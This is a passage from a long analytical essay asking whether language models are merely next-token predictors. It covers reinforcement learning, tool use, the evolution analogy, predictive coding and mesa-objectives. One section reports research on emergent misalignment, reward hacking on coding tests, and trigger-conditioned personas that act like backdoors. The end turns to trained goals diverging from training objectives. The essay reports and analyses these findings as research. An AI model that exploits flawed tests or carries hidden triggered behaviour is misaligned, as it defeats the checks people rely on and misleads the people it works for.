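Here $\sigma$ is the spread of the rewards, $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and $A_i$ sets how strongly to reinforce an attempt. If every attempt in a group fails, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards. With a success rate of one in a thousand and eight attempts per group, more than 99 per cent of groups contain no successes.

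In their experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of 0.5 percentage points. The team then gave each model a few of a teacher's worked solutions to problems just beyond its reach before each of three rounds of reinforcement learning. The resulting models scored 9.8 points above the base models. Since the new ideas came from the teacher, the result fits what Yue and colleagues found about distillation, but it also shows that reinforcement learning can build on a small amount of outside help.

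Partial credit can have the same effect without a teacher. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a small model produced a target response about 0.5 per cent of the time. Training failed when only the complete response earned a reward, but rewarding partial progress raised the rate to nearly 50 per cent. In a reasoning task from the same paper, the model combined partial steps into valid solutions that differed from those in its earlier training data. The obstacle is much the same as in the route-finding task, where gradient descent had no slope to follow until the researchers changed the training.

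Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) provide the cleanest evidence about strategies in *Select and Improve*. They invented an arithmetic with shuffled names for the numbers 0 to 10, so that a small Qwen model couldn't rely on sums it had already learned. In some problems the model had to find the result of several operations on a starting number, and in others it had to find the starting number from the result. They trained some copies of the model to work forward through the operations, some to work backward and some to do either at random. All of them scored about 80 per cent on short problems.

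The researchers then trained all the models with reinforcement learning on longer problems. The forward-only models levelled off at about 60 per cent and the backward-only models at about 50. The models that knew both methods reached at least 95 per cent, because they learned which method suited which problem. They also got better at carrying the methods out. No model invented a method it hadn't been taught.

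Some studies that claim to find new abilities use too few attempts to show it. *KARL* (2026) reports that a trained agent did better with two attempts than its base model with sixteen, and presents this as proof that training did more than sharpen existing abilities. But sharpening alone could produce this result. If a base model solves a problem on 2 per cent of attempts and training raises this to 30 per cent, the base model succeeds within sixteen attempts 28 per cent of the time, and the trained one succeeds within two attempts 51 per cent of the time. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) has a similar limitation. It found gains at both one and 32 attempts on school mathematics, but the base models in Yue and colleagues' experiments sometimes needed hundreds of attempts to catch up.

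*Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that models recalled facts much more easily after reinforcement learning, but their lead over the base models narrowed as the number of attempts approached 256. This suggests that the training mostly made facts the models had already stored easier to retrieve.

The best evidence that later training adds something new comes from tasks with many steps. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied agents, systems that act, get a result and act again. The trained models stayed ahead of the base models even as the number of attempts grew, yet their individual actions were no better. In the same situation, the trained model chose the better action only 46.8 per cent of the time in a coding task and 42.8 per cent in a game.

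The trained model recovered from mistakes better than the base model. After the team inserted a wrong action, the trained model made the better next move in about two-thirds of cases and completed 38.5 per cent of the coding tasks, compared with 22.9 per cent for the base model. In the earlier calculation of how errors build up, this corresponds to a higher recovery rate $r$ with no improvement in the error rate $e$. The advantage shrank, and on some tasks reversed, when the team allowed only a few turns.

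Whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on whether one looks at single actions or whole runs. The base model may have given each action a reasonable probability, but a whole successful run such a low one that it would hardly ever have produced it. Reliability also matters in use, because a model that finds the right answer once in 256 attempts is of little help to someone who can't tell which attempt is right.

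For short problems with a reward only at the end, reinforcement learning seems mainly to make existing abilities reliable. It can do more when training includes partial rewards, help from a teacher or many turns. I wouldn't extend these conclusions to the largest commercial models, because most of these experiments used small open models and far less training.

Piper's claim that almost all of a chatbot's intelligent behaviour comes from work done after pretraining therefore looks exaggerated. Her reader was probably closer to the truth about where the abilities come from. But if the base model, which is trained only to predict text, can already produce valid solutions to hard mathematics problems, then the objection the reader was defending fails even for the systems that best fit its premise.

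### The model and the product

Piper asked Claude Code, a program that lets Claude run commands on a computer, to get GPT-2 running on her laptop, and it did so within five minutes. In another tab, it was modifying a video game for her. When the game crashed, it found her latest screenshot, read the error message and fixed the fault.

In such a product, some of the tokens the model writes form a command, and the surrounding software runs it and adds the result to the text for the next round. Lin therefore argues that claims about what a system can do should name the whole system, including its tools and sampling method. One of his examples is GeneGPT, which let a language model query online databases of genetic information. It scored 0.83 on a test of questions about genes, while language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. These were different models, so the tools may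 not explain the entire gap, but looking up a gene's location is clearly more reliable than guessing it from memory.

Lin also separates three kinds of memory that people tend to confuse. A model's parameters hold what it learned in training and stay fixed while people use it. The text it is given, including the conversation so far, is a temporary memory of limited size. A product may also keep notes, documents or user profiles outside the network and insert them into that text when they seem relevant. If a chatbot remembers your name next week, it has probably read it in a stored note, since its parameters haven't changed.

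The people who use a system can matter as much as its software. Lin describes a trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnosis than doctors without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. In a later trial, doctors and the AI first assessed each case separately, and the AI then combined the two assessments. These doctors were 82 to 85 per cent accurate, compared with 75 per cent for doctors using ordinary resources.

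Post-training methods such as instruction tuning and reinforcement learning change the same parameters that store the model's knowledge, whereas a filter that blocks certain answers sits outside the network. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model with downloadable parameters, is censored in both ways. Its official app interrupts or overwrites some answers about politically sensitive subjects, but the model also avoids these subjects when someone runs it without the app. Other groups have removed much of the censorship in the model itself by training it further or editing its parameters, and they report that its reasoning remained largely intact.

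### What a model learns beyond the task

The objectives used after pretraining also don't fully determine how a model behaves. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer programming requests with code that contained security flaws, without mentioning them. The models then began to behave badly on subjects unrelated to programming, praising Nazis, lying about facts and giving dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one of the Qwen coding models.

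The training examples contained only programming requests. A model that writes flawed code and otherwise behaves as before could have the same loss on them as a model that has become malicious in general. The objective doesn't favour either one, just as it didn't favour carrying digits over the remainder rule in the addition example.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same flawed code but changed the requests, so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. These models didn't become broadly misaligned. The researchers suggested that the teaching purpose can account for the insecure code without implying that the assistant means harm.

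The two sets of examples differ less sharply than they first appeared to. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4.1 in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). Models trained on the teaching examples gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When the question came with a note about preparing class materials, like the requests in the training data, 7.1 per cent of answers were misaligned. With GPT-4o, the figure was only 0.3 per cent, so the same examples affected the two models differently.

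Ordinary training data can hide the problem in a similar way. Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure code with harmless conversations, so that only 20 per cent of the examples contained flawed code. GPT-4o then behaved well in the standard test, but when it was told to format its answers as Python code, 22.3 per cent of them were misaligned. The mixed data is about equally consistent with a model that misbehaves only when programming and one that also misbehaves on other questions that resemble code, and both would do well in the standard test.

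Reinforcement learning has the same weakness. If training rewards a model for writing code that passes tests, the model can earn the reward by solving the problem or by exploiting a flaw in the tests, which is called reward hacking. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that a model that learned to reward hack during training on real coding environments also became misaligned in other ways. Whether such a model comes to want reward is a separate question.

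The Anthropic team then changed the training prompt to tell the model that exploiting the tests was allowed. Dubiński and colleagues describe how this substantially reduced the broader misalignment. The reward still didn't distinguish honest solutions from exploits, but the model now learned to exploit the tests in a different context. The same code can break a rule or use a permitted shortcut, depending on the prompt, and each implies something different about how to behave elsewhere.

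Researchers call this method inoculation prompting, and it also works with ordinary fine-tuning. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three narrow sets of bad examples during training. When tested without that instruction after training, the models showed almost none of the broader misalignment, though they still learned the narrow behaviour. A plausible explanation is that the instruction already makes the bad answers likely, so training does less to change how the model behaves without it.

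However, the instruction can become a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, along with many harmless examples. The training prompt told the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Most of the models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler without such a prompt, but did so almost every time with the training prompt. Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt an unexpected character, often had this effect.

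These results are somewhat predictable. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) measured how close a question was to the fine-tuning examples in the base model's internal activity. The closer it was, the more misaligned the model's answer tended to be after fine-tuning. The researchers could predict this before any fine-tuning, but they needed the base model and the examples. The loss formula would not have helped, since it is the same for secure and insecure code.

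Chance also affects how a model turns out. Dubiński and colleagues tested models that had the same objective, examples and training prompt, and differed only in their random seeds. Given the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some never claimed to be Hitler, while others did so in as many as 90 per cent of their answers.

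## The comparison with evolution as a reply to the objection

Kelsey Piper answered the "only a next-token predictor" objection by pointing to post-training. Some of her readers replied that post-training only adds layers to a machine that still runs on prediction. Scott Alexander thinks the objection fails even if those readers are right. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in February 2026, he argues that the objection confuses the process that shaped a system with the way the system works. His main example is the human brain. Natural selection shaped it for reproduction, but people can use it to do arithmetic without thinking about reproduction.

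### Alexander's argument

The argument has three premises:

1. Natural selection shaped human brains by favouring whatever helped people survive and reproduce.
2. A person who uses such a brain to solve a maths problem thinks about the maths, not about reproduction.
3. Next-token prediction shaped language models in a similar way.

Therefore a language model need not work by thinking about which token is likely to come next.

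Reproduction doesn't appear in the person's thoughts even as a distant goal. A student solving a maths problem thinks about the maths, not about how the right answer leads to good grades, then to a good job, money, survival and children. Alexander's most extreme case is a monk who swears an oath of celibacy. The monk makes this decision with a brain that selection shaped for reproduction, but his circumstances are so unlike those of his ancestors that his brain no longer serves that end.

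This is a good answer to the popular argument, which relied on the premise that a system trained only to do X does only X. Humans are a clear counterexample, which is enough to refute that premise whatever turns out to be true of AI. A defender could insist that humans are just survival-and-reproduction machines, and Alexander grants that in some sense they are. But that doesn't prevent them from understanding long division, so being "just" a next-token predictor in the same sense wouldn't prevent a model from understanding it either.

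The comparison with evolution works better for a model's mechanism and aims than for its output. A student solving a problem with a pencil isn't reproducing, whereas a model solving the same problem does produce next-token probabilities at every step. But this difference doesn't save the objection, because this output format doesn't rule out reasoning.

Alexander separates the process that designs a system from the learning that happens inside it, and lines up humans and AIs level by level.

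| Level | Humans | AIs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outer process | Evolution, which favours survival and reproduction | AI companies, which design models for profit |
| Learning | The brain predicts its next sensory input | The network predicts the next token |
| What learning produces | A world model and ordinary thinking, such as carrying the one | A world model and, he argues, ordinary thinking too |
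| Low-level detail | Doughnut-shaped patterns of activity in cells that track location | The twisting curves that interpretability researchers found in the line-break study |

Alexander admits that comparing reproduction with next-token prediction mixes two levels of the table, since reproduction belongs to the outer process and next-token prediction belongs to the learning. The AI counterpart of a human who is "just" a reproduction machine would be a model that is "just" a profit machine. He uses the simpler comparison anyway because he thinks it is better for teaching, as many of the people he is arguing with probably haven't heard that brains may learn by prediction.

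The mismatch doesn't matter for refuting the general premise, because any process that shapes a system by one criterion can serve as a counterexample, but it does matter for estimating how much of the objective shows up in the finished system. Evolution influences a brain through the genome and doesn't correct a student's sums, whereas next-token training corrects a model's predictions of sums, token by token. Prediction would therefore plausibly leave more traces in a model's arithmetic than reproduction leaves in a student's, and the experiments with shift ciphers did find traces of that kind.

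### Organisms as adaptation-executers

The distinction between what shaped an organism and what the organism is doing comes from evolutionary psychology. John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of the field, defended it in *The Past Explains the Present* (1990). They were criticising colleagues who explained human behaviour by looking for ways it maximises inclusive genetic fitness today, meaning an organism's success in passing on its genes through its own offspring and through its effect on relatives' offspring. Tooby and Cosmides argued that selection can't respond to present conditions. It produced adaptations, features that solved recurring problems for an organism's ancestors, which keep operating whether or not they still help.

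One of their examples comes from Israeli kibbutzim, where unrelated children grew up together in small groups from infancy. As adults, they had little sexual interest in one another. Tooby and Cosmides attribute this to a mechanism against incest that treats long, close contact in the first years of life as a sign of kinship. Among hunter-gatherers, the children someone grew up with were often relatives, so the sign was reliable. In a kibbutz, the mechanism made people avoid suitable partners. It explains this avoidance without any hidden benefit. A researcher who assumed that people maximise fitness might look for one, for example that strangers are easier to deceive than people who have known you since infancy.

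Tooby and Cosmides describe a "seductive error" that leads people to treat the evolutionary process and psychological mechanisms as a single level. They think it comes from a general fondness for talking about purposes. Even physicists say that a muon, an unstable particle, "wants to decay", which is harmless if nobody takes it literally. Someone who infers "people strive to reproduce" from "selection favours reproduction" has taken this kind of talk literally. The inference from "training lowers prediction loss" to "the model is only trying to predict" has the same form.

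The best-known statement of the principle comes from Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*: "Individual organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers." The LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* also quotes their reason, that selection cannot "see" an individual in a specific situation and tailor its behaviour to that situation. The wiki adds that if taste buds maximised fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful.

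Eliezer Yudkowsky brought the idea to readers interested in AI with *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007). He compares an organism to a screwdriver. The screwdriver exists because a designer imagined it turning screws. Its consequence may be a cut hand, and its meaning depends on whether the user is, say, a murderer looking for a weapon or a child who wants a chisel. Only its shape is in the screwdriver itself. A Phillips screwdriver won't turn into a flat-head one when used on the wrong screw, however clear the designer's intention was.

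For a language model, the cause is the training run, the shape is the mechanism, and the meaning is whatever people take the model to be. "It was trained to predict tokens" describes the cause, but finding out the shape requires examining the network.

The contrast between executing and maximising is easy to exaggerate. A chess program only executes instructions, but that is how it finds moves that are likely to win. People are poor fitness-maximisers because they don't adjust when an adaptation stops working. Sugar and fat were scarce for most of human history, and taste buds still make people want them where they are plentiful and harmful. Some writers use this gap between selection and behaviour as a warning about the goals of AI systems, but the reply to the objection only requires that such a gap can exist.

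Tooby and Cosmides also weaken Alexander's claim that all our faculties can be explained by their effects on survival and reproduction. They divide the results of evolution into adaptations, by-products of adaptations and random effects. Algebra is far too recent for selection to have built a faculty for it, so mathematical ability is probably a by-product of abilities that helped our ancestors in other ways. Training a language model rewards algebra more directly, because a network that can factor a quadratic has a lower loss on every algebra textbook in its training data.

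### Whether brains learn by prediction

By Alexander's levels, next-token prediction should be compared with learning in the brain. According to predictive coding, a theory neuroscientists first developed for vision, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and uses the errors to improve its model of the world. Someone who meets a tiger can best predict the roar, the leap and the pain by knowing about tigers. Alexander suggests that a child learns to add partly because only addition correctly predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", though he calls this an oversimplification. If the theory is right, people and language models learn from nearly the same objective, and anyone who cites that objective to deny that models think would have to deny that people think too.

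Some of the evidence comes from recordings of brain activity in people listening to stories. In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) found that people predict the next word of a story well, and that their predictions match GPT-2's when the model has enough context. They also reported that brain activity carried information about a word before the listener heard it, and concluded that the brain, like GPT-2, is constantly predicting the next word.

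Studies like this use an encoding model, which works like a linear probe but predicts brain activity. Researchers play someone a story, give the same story to a language model, and use the model's activations to predict the activity at each point in the brain. They then test the predictions on a different story. In *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023) applied this method to brain scans of 304 people. Language models' activations predicted the scans, and adding information about words further ahead improved the predictions. They took this as evidence that the brain predicts over several timescales at once, while language models predict only nearby words.

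Other researchers had noticed that representations that predict the next word better also fit brain activity better. Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, tested whether this is evidence that the brain predicts words. They took 97 representations of language from a range of systems, including GPT-2, grammar taggers and translation programs, and measured how well each one predicted brain scans of five people who had listened to about five hours of stories. Across the 97, this fit correlated at 0.847 with how well a representation predicted the next word. It correlated slightly more strongly, at 0.864, with a measure of how useful a representation was for reconstructing the others, and at 0.780 with how well a representation predicted the internal activity of a program that translates English into German.

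If the first correlation showed that the brain does predictive coding, the same reasoning would show that the brain's objective is translation into German, yet none of the five people spoke fluent German. Antonello and Huth offer a simpler explanation, which is that some representations capture many kinds of information about language that are useful for predicting words, translating and modelling brains.

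Antonello and Huth also compared layers within GPT-2. Later layers are better at predicting the next word, so if the brain represents such predictions, the last layer should explain some brain activity that earlier layers can't. In the smaller GPT-2, the ninth of twelve layers fit best, and the last layer explained nothing beyond it anywhere in the cortex. Supporters of predictive coding can reply that the brain predicts concepts rather than particular words. Antonello and Huth find that plausible, but ask what result would then count against the theory. They say that this kind of study doesn't support predictive coding, but that their findings aren't evidence against it either.

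The brain activity that precedes a word could also be a response to earlier words rather than a prediction. Neighbouring words carry information about each other, so a brain that only responds to "Statue of" already holds information about "Liberty". Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding* with two systems that make no predictions. One represented only the current word and the other only the current sound. Both showed the same signs of "prediction" as the brain, as Antonello (2026) explains in *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*. The usual statistical correction for links between neighbouring words did not remove the problem.

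*Reassessing prediction in the brain* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. It found the early signal again in two kinds of recording, and the signal remained after it controlled for correlations in the speech. If the brain had activated a word in advance, the pattern of activity before the word should have stably matched the pattern after it, but it did not. There were clear signs that activity continued to represent earlier words.

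The best evidence that brains predict language comes from how they respond to surprising words. A word's surprisal is minus the logarithm of its probability in context, which is also the training loss on a token. *Linguistics and human brain* (2026), a review, reports that surprisal reliably predicts brain responses, including the N400, a change in voltage that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word. *Neural recordings of continuous speech reveal robust signatures of prediction* (2025) found responses related to prediction at the level of sounds, words and sentences in people who had learned English as a second language. Brains are clearly sensitive to how predictable a word is, but it's harder to show that they predict the word beforehand, since an unlikely word might take more work to fit into the sentence once it arrives.

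Most of this research also doesn't test Alexander's claim that prediction errors trained the brain. It records what adult brains do during a story, and an adult could predict words constantly after learning them in some other way. Brains also have other sources of feedback, including reward. Yudkowsky describes a taste bud as a sensor connected to reinforcement circuitry that makes the organism want more food like the food it just ate. Unlike the comparison with reproduction, which mixes two levels, the comparison with brains matches Alexander's levels, but it depends on an unsettled theory rather than only on natural selection.

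### Selection and function

People who call a model a next-token predictor sometimes mean that prediction is what the model is for. On an influential view, a thing's function depends on its history, specifically on what a designer or natural selection shaped it to do. Happening to be useful is not enough. Symons (1990) similarly argues in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* that calling a trait an adaptation means claiming that its advantage over the alternatives helped to produce it. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but animals with hearts did better because of the pumping.

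The philosopher Elliott Sober introduced two terms for this difference in *The Nature of Selection* (1984). His example is a toy in which balls fall through layers of holes that get smaller towards the bottom. Only the smallest balls get all the way down, and they happen to be green. There was selection *of* green balls, because they reached the bottom, but selection *for* small size, because their size let them through.

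An equation that the geneticist George Price published in 1970 shows why counting balls can't reveal this difference. If offspring inherit a trait exactly, selection changes its average value $\bar z$ by

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\text{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w}$$

where $w$ is fitness and the covariance measures how closely the trait goes with it. Suppose there are 50 small green balls and 50 large red ones, with a fitness of 1 for a ball that gets through and 0 for one that doesn't. For smallness, the covariance is 0.25 and the average fitness is 0.5, so the share of small balls rises by 0.5, from half to all. The numbers for greenness are exactly the same.

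The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini built a notorious attack on Darwinism around this problem in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010). They argue that selection acts on whole creatures, so if two traits always occur together, the theory of natural selection can't determine which one selection was for. Breeders who wanted better wool or more milk also got animals with floppy ears and curly tails. They can tell us that they weren't selecting for the ears, but in nature there is no breeder to ask.

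Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini report in an update for the paperback that most reviewers were hostile. In the same update, they accept that there is a fact about which trait causes fitness and that scientists can discover it by studying particular cases. They only deny that a general theory of selection provides the answer, which is a much smaller problem than the book's title suggests. If we paint a few of the small balls red, they still fall through the holes, which shows that selection was for size rather than color. An experiment that changes an activation inside a network but keeps the prompt the same works in much the same way.

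Sober's distinction helps clarify what training selects for. Gradient descent strengthens whatever makes the right token more probable. If a group of features represents Texas and thereby makes "Austin" more likely after a question about Dallas, training built those features because of what they represent. On the historical view, their function is to identify the state. The whole network's function can still be to predict, just as a heart's function is to pump blood even though hearts exist because they helped animals reproduce. A network whose function is to predict could therefore have parts whose function is to reason.

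Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini's doubt is more serious for networks than it might seem, because developers are only partly like breeders. They can say what they hoped to select for, but gradient descent responds only to the loss. In the addition example, carrying digits and the remainder rule had the same loss, so a network's history doesn't settle which of them training selected for. This can leave the network's function unclear, even though anyone can test what it does by giving it 123 + 456.

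### Play-Doh, WD-40 and genes

Functions can also change, and Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) argue in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* that this has happened to language models. They first ask why anyone stops at "next-token predictor", since at a lower level the network only multiplies numbers and could be called just a number cruncher. They answer that developers adjusted those numbers to make the network predict tokens. But if the aim of development determines how we should describe the network, then the aims of later development matter too.

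Grzankowski and colleagues use the example of Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner. When children started playing with it, the manufacturer sold it as a toy and improved it for play with new colours and moulds. It became a toy because people both used it and redesigned it as one. WD-40's makers developed it to displace water from machine parts, but many people use it to lubricate things and remove rust. Since there is little evidence that the company has changed the basic formula for those uses, Grzankowski and colleagues say it is still "just a water displacer". They argue that language models are like Play-Doh because instruction tuning and human feedback reshape them to answer questions, give advice and tell jokes.

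This gives the right result for a chatbot but an awkward one for a base model. A base model has had no later development, so by this standard it is like WD-40 and remains just a next-token predictor, however many maths problems it can solve. But a function is different from an ability. WD-40 loosens a rusty hinge whatever its makers intended, and a base model could still reason even if its only function is to predict tokens. This point is a better answer to the popular objection than the conclusion Grzankowski and colleagues draw from the WD-40 example.

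Grzankowski and colleagues also argue that calling a model a token predictor doesn't explain its particular abilities. Suppose one model has learned to answer questions about baseball and another to give baking advice. The first can name the pitchers who threw no-hitters in the 1970s but can't tell you how to whisk an egg. Both models predict tokens, so that description can't explain the difference. The authors compare people who think it can with biologists who take the gene's-eye view, on which genes are the only units that natural selection acts on.

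They think this view leaves out too much. Some genes copy themselves at the expense of the genome around them, which makes sense only if selection also acts to preserve the genome as a working whole. An embryo's development depends on its surroundings and the arrangement of its cells as well as its DNA. The philosopher David Hull therefore distinguished replicators, such as genes, which get copied, from interactors, such as organisms, which interact with their environment and whose success determines which replicators spread. In a language model, tokens correspond to genes, and sentences and paragraphs correspond to organisms. Describing how tokens follow one another explains how the model assembles a paragraph, but not why the paragraph is a sensible answer.

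There is also a mathematical connection. If a share $p_i$ of a population has trait $i$, with fitness $f_i$, then after one generation the share is

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i f_i}{\bar f}$$

where $\bar f$ is the average fitness. Two equally common traits with fitnesses of 3 and 1 have shares of 75 and 25 per cent after one generation, and 90 and 10 per cent after two. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that simple reinforcement learning works the same way, with the probabilities of responses in place of shares of a population. The formula for ideal reinforcement learning with a penalty is a case of this. It amounts to one generation of selection in which an answer with reward $r$ has a fitness of $e^{r/\beta}$. That is how "Venus" went from 10 to 86 per cent.

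Both parts of this argument have limits. A defender of the objection can explain the difference between baseball and baking by pointing to the training data, since each model predicts a different kind of text, without saying that either model reasons. Grzankowski and colleagues conclude only that language models are next-token predictors that also map networks of associations between tokens, which many sceptics would accept and call word statistics. The mathematical connection is real for reinforcement learning but less direct for pretraining, where the text supplies the right token and the model doesn't have to try one and see whether it succeeds.

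The biology is also less unified than these replies suggest. Tooby and Cosmides treat fitness as a property of genes and designs, and cite Richard Dawkins, who made the gene's-eye view famous, in support. Grzankowski and colleagues model their argument on the failure of that view. But someone who rejects one account of selection can still use the other argument, because both arguments need only the fact that a process can shape a system without being a description of how the system works.

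### Training as evolution

In *The Darwinian mind of the machine*, van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro (2026) go further and say that training a language model literally belongs with evolution rather than learning. They are linguists who dispute the claim that language models refute Noam Chomsky's theory of an inborn universal grammar. Their example is the Dutch phrase "dat is" ("that is"), which speakers can shorten to "das" in "dat is goed" ("that is good") but not in "ik weet wat dat is" ("I know what that is"). Nobody teaches children this rule, and Chomsky's followers argue that children hear too little evidence to work it out. Google's Gemini can also tell the two cases apart, so some people conclude that ordinary learning is enough.

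Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro reply that the model's training is more like the evolution of the species than the childhood of one speaker. They borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's classification of creatures. Darwinian creatures have behaviour that selection fixed before birth, Skinnerian creatures learn from rewards, Popperian creatures try out actions in their imagination, and Gregorian creatures use tools such as language. They class language models as Darwinian creatures whose environment is text. The possible settings of the parameters are the population, each step of gradient descent is a small mutation, and prediction error determines what survives. On this view, models and humans may have arrived at similar grammars by convergent evolution, as bats and birds separately evolved wings.

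This view would remove the mismatch in Alexander's argument. If pretraining is the model's evolution, then prediction and reproduction belong to the same level, and the simple comparison is accurate.

The evidence for the comparison is weak in places. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro say a person would need 2,855 years to read GPT-3's training text, a figure they got from ChatGPT and use to show that training takes place on an evolutionary scale. Even if the figure is correct, it is only about 115 human generations, while they say language took tens to hundreds of thousands of years to evolve. They also write that a model goes through more generations of selection than the whole history of life because it has billions of updates. But each training step updates all the parameters together, and the OLMo 2 stage that researchers re-ran had fewer than 24,000 steps.

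Mutation also differs from gradient descent. Mutations arise whether or not they help, and selection later removes most of the harmful ones. Gradient descent calculates a helpful direction before it changes anything, and it changes one network instead of choosing among many. In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman regards this as a difference in efficiency, since backpropagation computes the kind of update that selection finds by trial and error, but much faster. But both processes build complicated things through small changes, so both have difficulty reaching a mechanism that is useless until it is complete.

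It may be better to ask how closely training resembles evolution than whether it is evolution. Boudry and Friederich make this point about AI development in general in *The Selfish Machine*, arguing that evolutionary processes can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. Gradient descent has cumulative change and a criterion of success, but no competing population or reproduction.

Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro describe the network's architecture as a "digital genome" that limits what the model can acquire. But if the architecture is the genome, training corresponds to what happens after conception, as Alexander sees it. They also make a prediction that could help decide what training corresponds to. If training gives a model something like an inborn grammar, the finished model should learn an unfamiliar human language from little data, but struggle with an invented one that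 breaks the rules all human languages share.

They also draw a very different lesson from evolution than Alexander does. They conclude that language models are pattern-matching systems with no purposes beyond predicting text, because that is all the models are trained to do. Tooby and Cosmides would call this the seductive error, since it infers the purposes of the product from the process that made it. The conclusion might still be true, but the comparison with evolution is a poor reason to believe it.

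### What the comparison leaves open

Selection for reproduction produced mathematicians, but it also produced oysters, ferns and bacteria, which can't do mathematics. So we can infer almost nothing about whether an organism can reason from the fact that this process shaped it, and not much about whether a network can reason from the fact that it was trained to predict the next token. The comparison shows that a process with no understanding can produce a system that has some, but whether pretraining has done so depends on the particular network.

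Alexander sometimes makes a stronger claim, that human and AI thinking both look normal at the level above the strange low-level details, and he gives carrying the one as an example. But Claude 3.5 Haiku adds by combining a rough estimate of the sum with its last digit, and researchers found no sign that it carries the one. This method is very different from looking up common words, but it also differs from how a schoolchild adds.

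Pretraining also differs from evolution in that a model learns from text rather than from living in the world. Selection acted on animals that had to find food and avoid predators, so a creature with false beliefs about tigers tended to leave fewer descendants. Pretraining doesn't penalize a model for being wrong about tigers if the text is wrong in the same way. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro compare the model to a fish, which evolved in water and can't breathe air. Alexander says he will deal with the difference between tokens and sensory input elsewhere.

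This objection supports Bender and Shanahan's doubts about a text-only model's connection to the world, but it lends little support to the claim that such a model can't reason. Text contains proofs, diagnoses and legal arguments, and training a model to predict them rewards reasoning far more directly than life on a reef did, so in that respect pretraining is a more promising source of reasoning than natural selection was.

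The size of what each process adjusts also matters. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares stress in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* that natural selection has to produce an entire brain from a small genome, while gradient descent adjusts every parameter directly. The human genome's three billion or so base pairs take up about 0.75 gigabytes at two bits each, while GPT-3's parameters take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. Buckman, who defends the comparison with evolution, raises this difference against his own view and suggests that developers may be putting more into parameters than biology puts into DNA.

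A genome that small can't list the words of a language or the faces in a village, so selection had to produce brains that learn. A network with 350 gigabytes has room for an enormous number of facts and special-purpose rules, and less need for a general method that would replace them. The collections of heuristics that researchers found in models' arithmetic are the sort of thing one would expect from a network with that much room. So although human evolution refutes the idea that a narrow objective can only produce a narrow system, it is a poor guide to how general a model's methods will be.

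## Whether a trained system aims at its training objective

Some writers compare training to evolution to warn about what AI systems will want. Evolution selected for reproduction but produced people who use contraception, so training an AI system to be helpful might produce one that pursues something else. The warning is hard to assess, partly because "aiming at" an objective can mean several things.

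### Three senses of aiming

Training can select a system because it scores well on an objective. The system can also behave as if it were pursuing that objective, or represent it as a goal and choose actions because they promote it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes three corresponding objectives. The base objective is the criterion training uses to choose between possible systems. The behavioural objective is what an ideal observer would infer from the system's behaviour. The mesa-objective is the criterion the system itself uses, if it searches through possible outputs or plans for the best one.

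Many systems never search, so they have no mesa-objective. A bottle cap, for example, does no searching. It keeps water in a bottle because a designer searched for a shape that would do so.

A thermostat is a less obvious case. Its makers designed it to keep a room at a chosen temperature, and it behaves as if it were trying to. It even stores a target, such as 20 degrees, and compares it with the sensor reading. But it doesn't compare possible actions, so by this definition it has no mesa-objective. A hot lamp next to the sensor makes the thermostat turn off the heating even in a cold room.

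Natural selection shaped human brains for inclusive genetic fitness, but people who use contraception don't behave as if they were pursuing it. Even a biologist who can define inclusive genetic fitness precisely may use contraception, so representing an objective isn't the same as having it as a goal. People who use contraception do have goals, such as finishing a degree or having two children instead of six, and they make plans to achieve them.

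Pretraining selects a base model for low next-token loss, and on ordinary text the model behaves as if it were trying to predict accurately. It can probably also explain what a loss function is, because its training text includes textbooks. None of this shows that it chooses its outputs in order to lower the loss.

The distinction matters most in new situations. As Hubinger and colleagues point out, once training has finished, the base objective no longer affects what the system does. They imagine training an agent to find the door in a maze when every door is red. Two objectives then give the same reward in every training maze:

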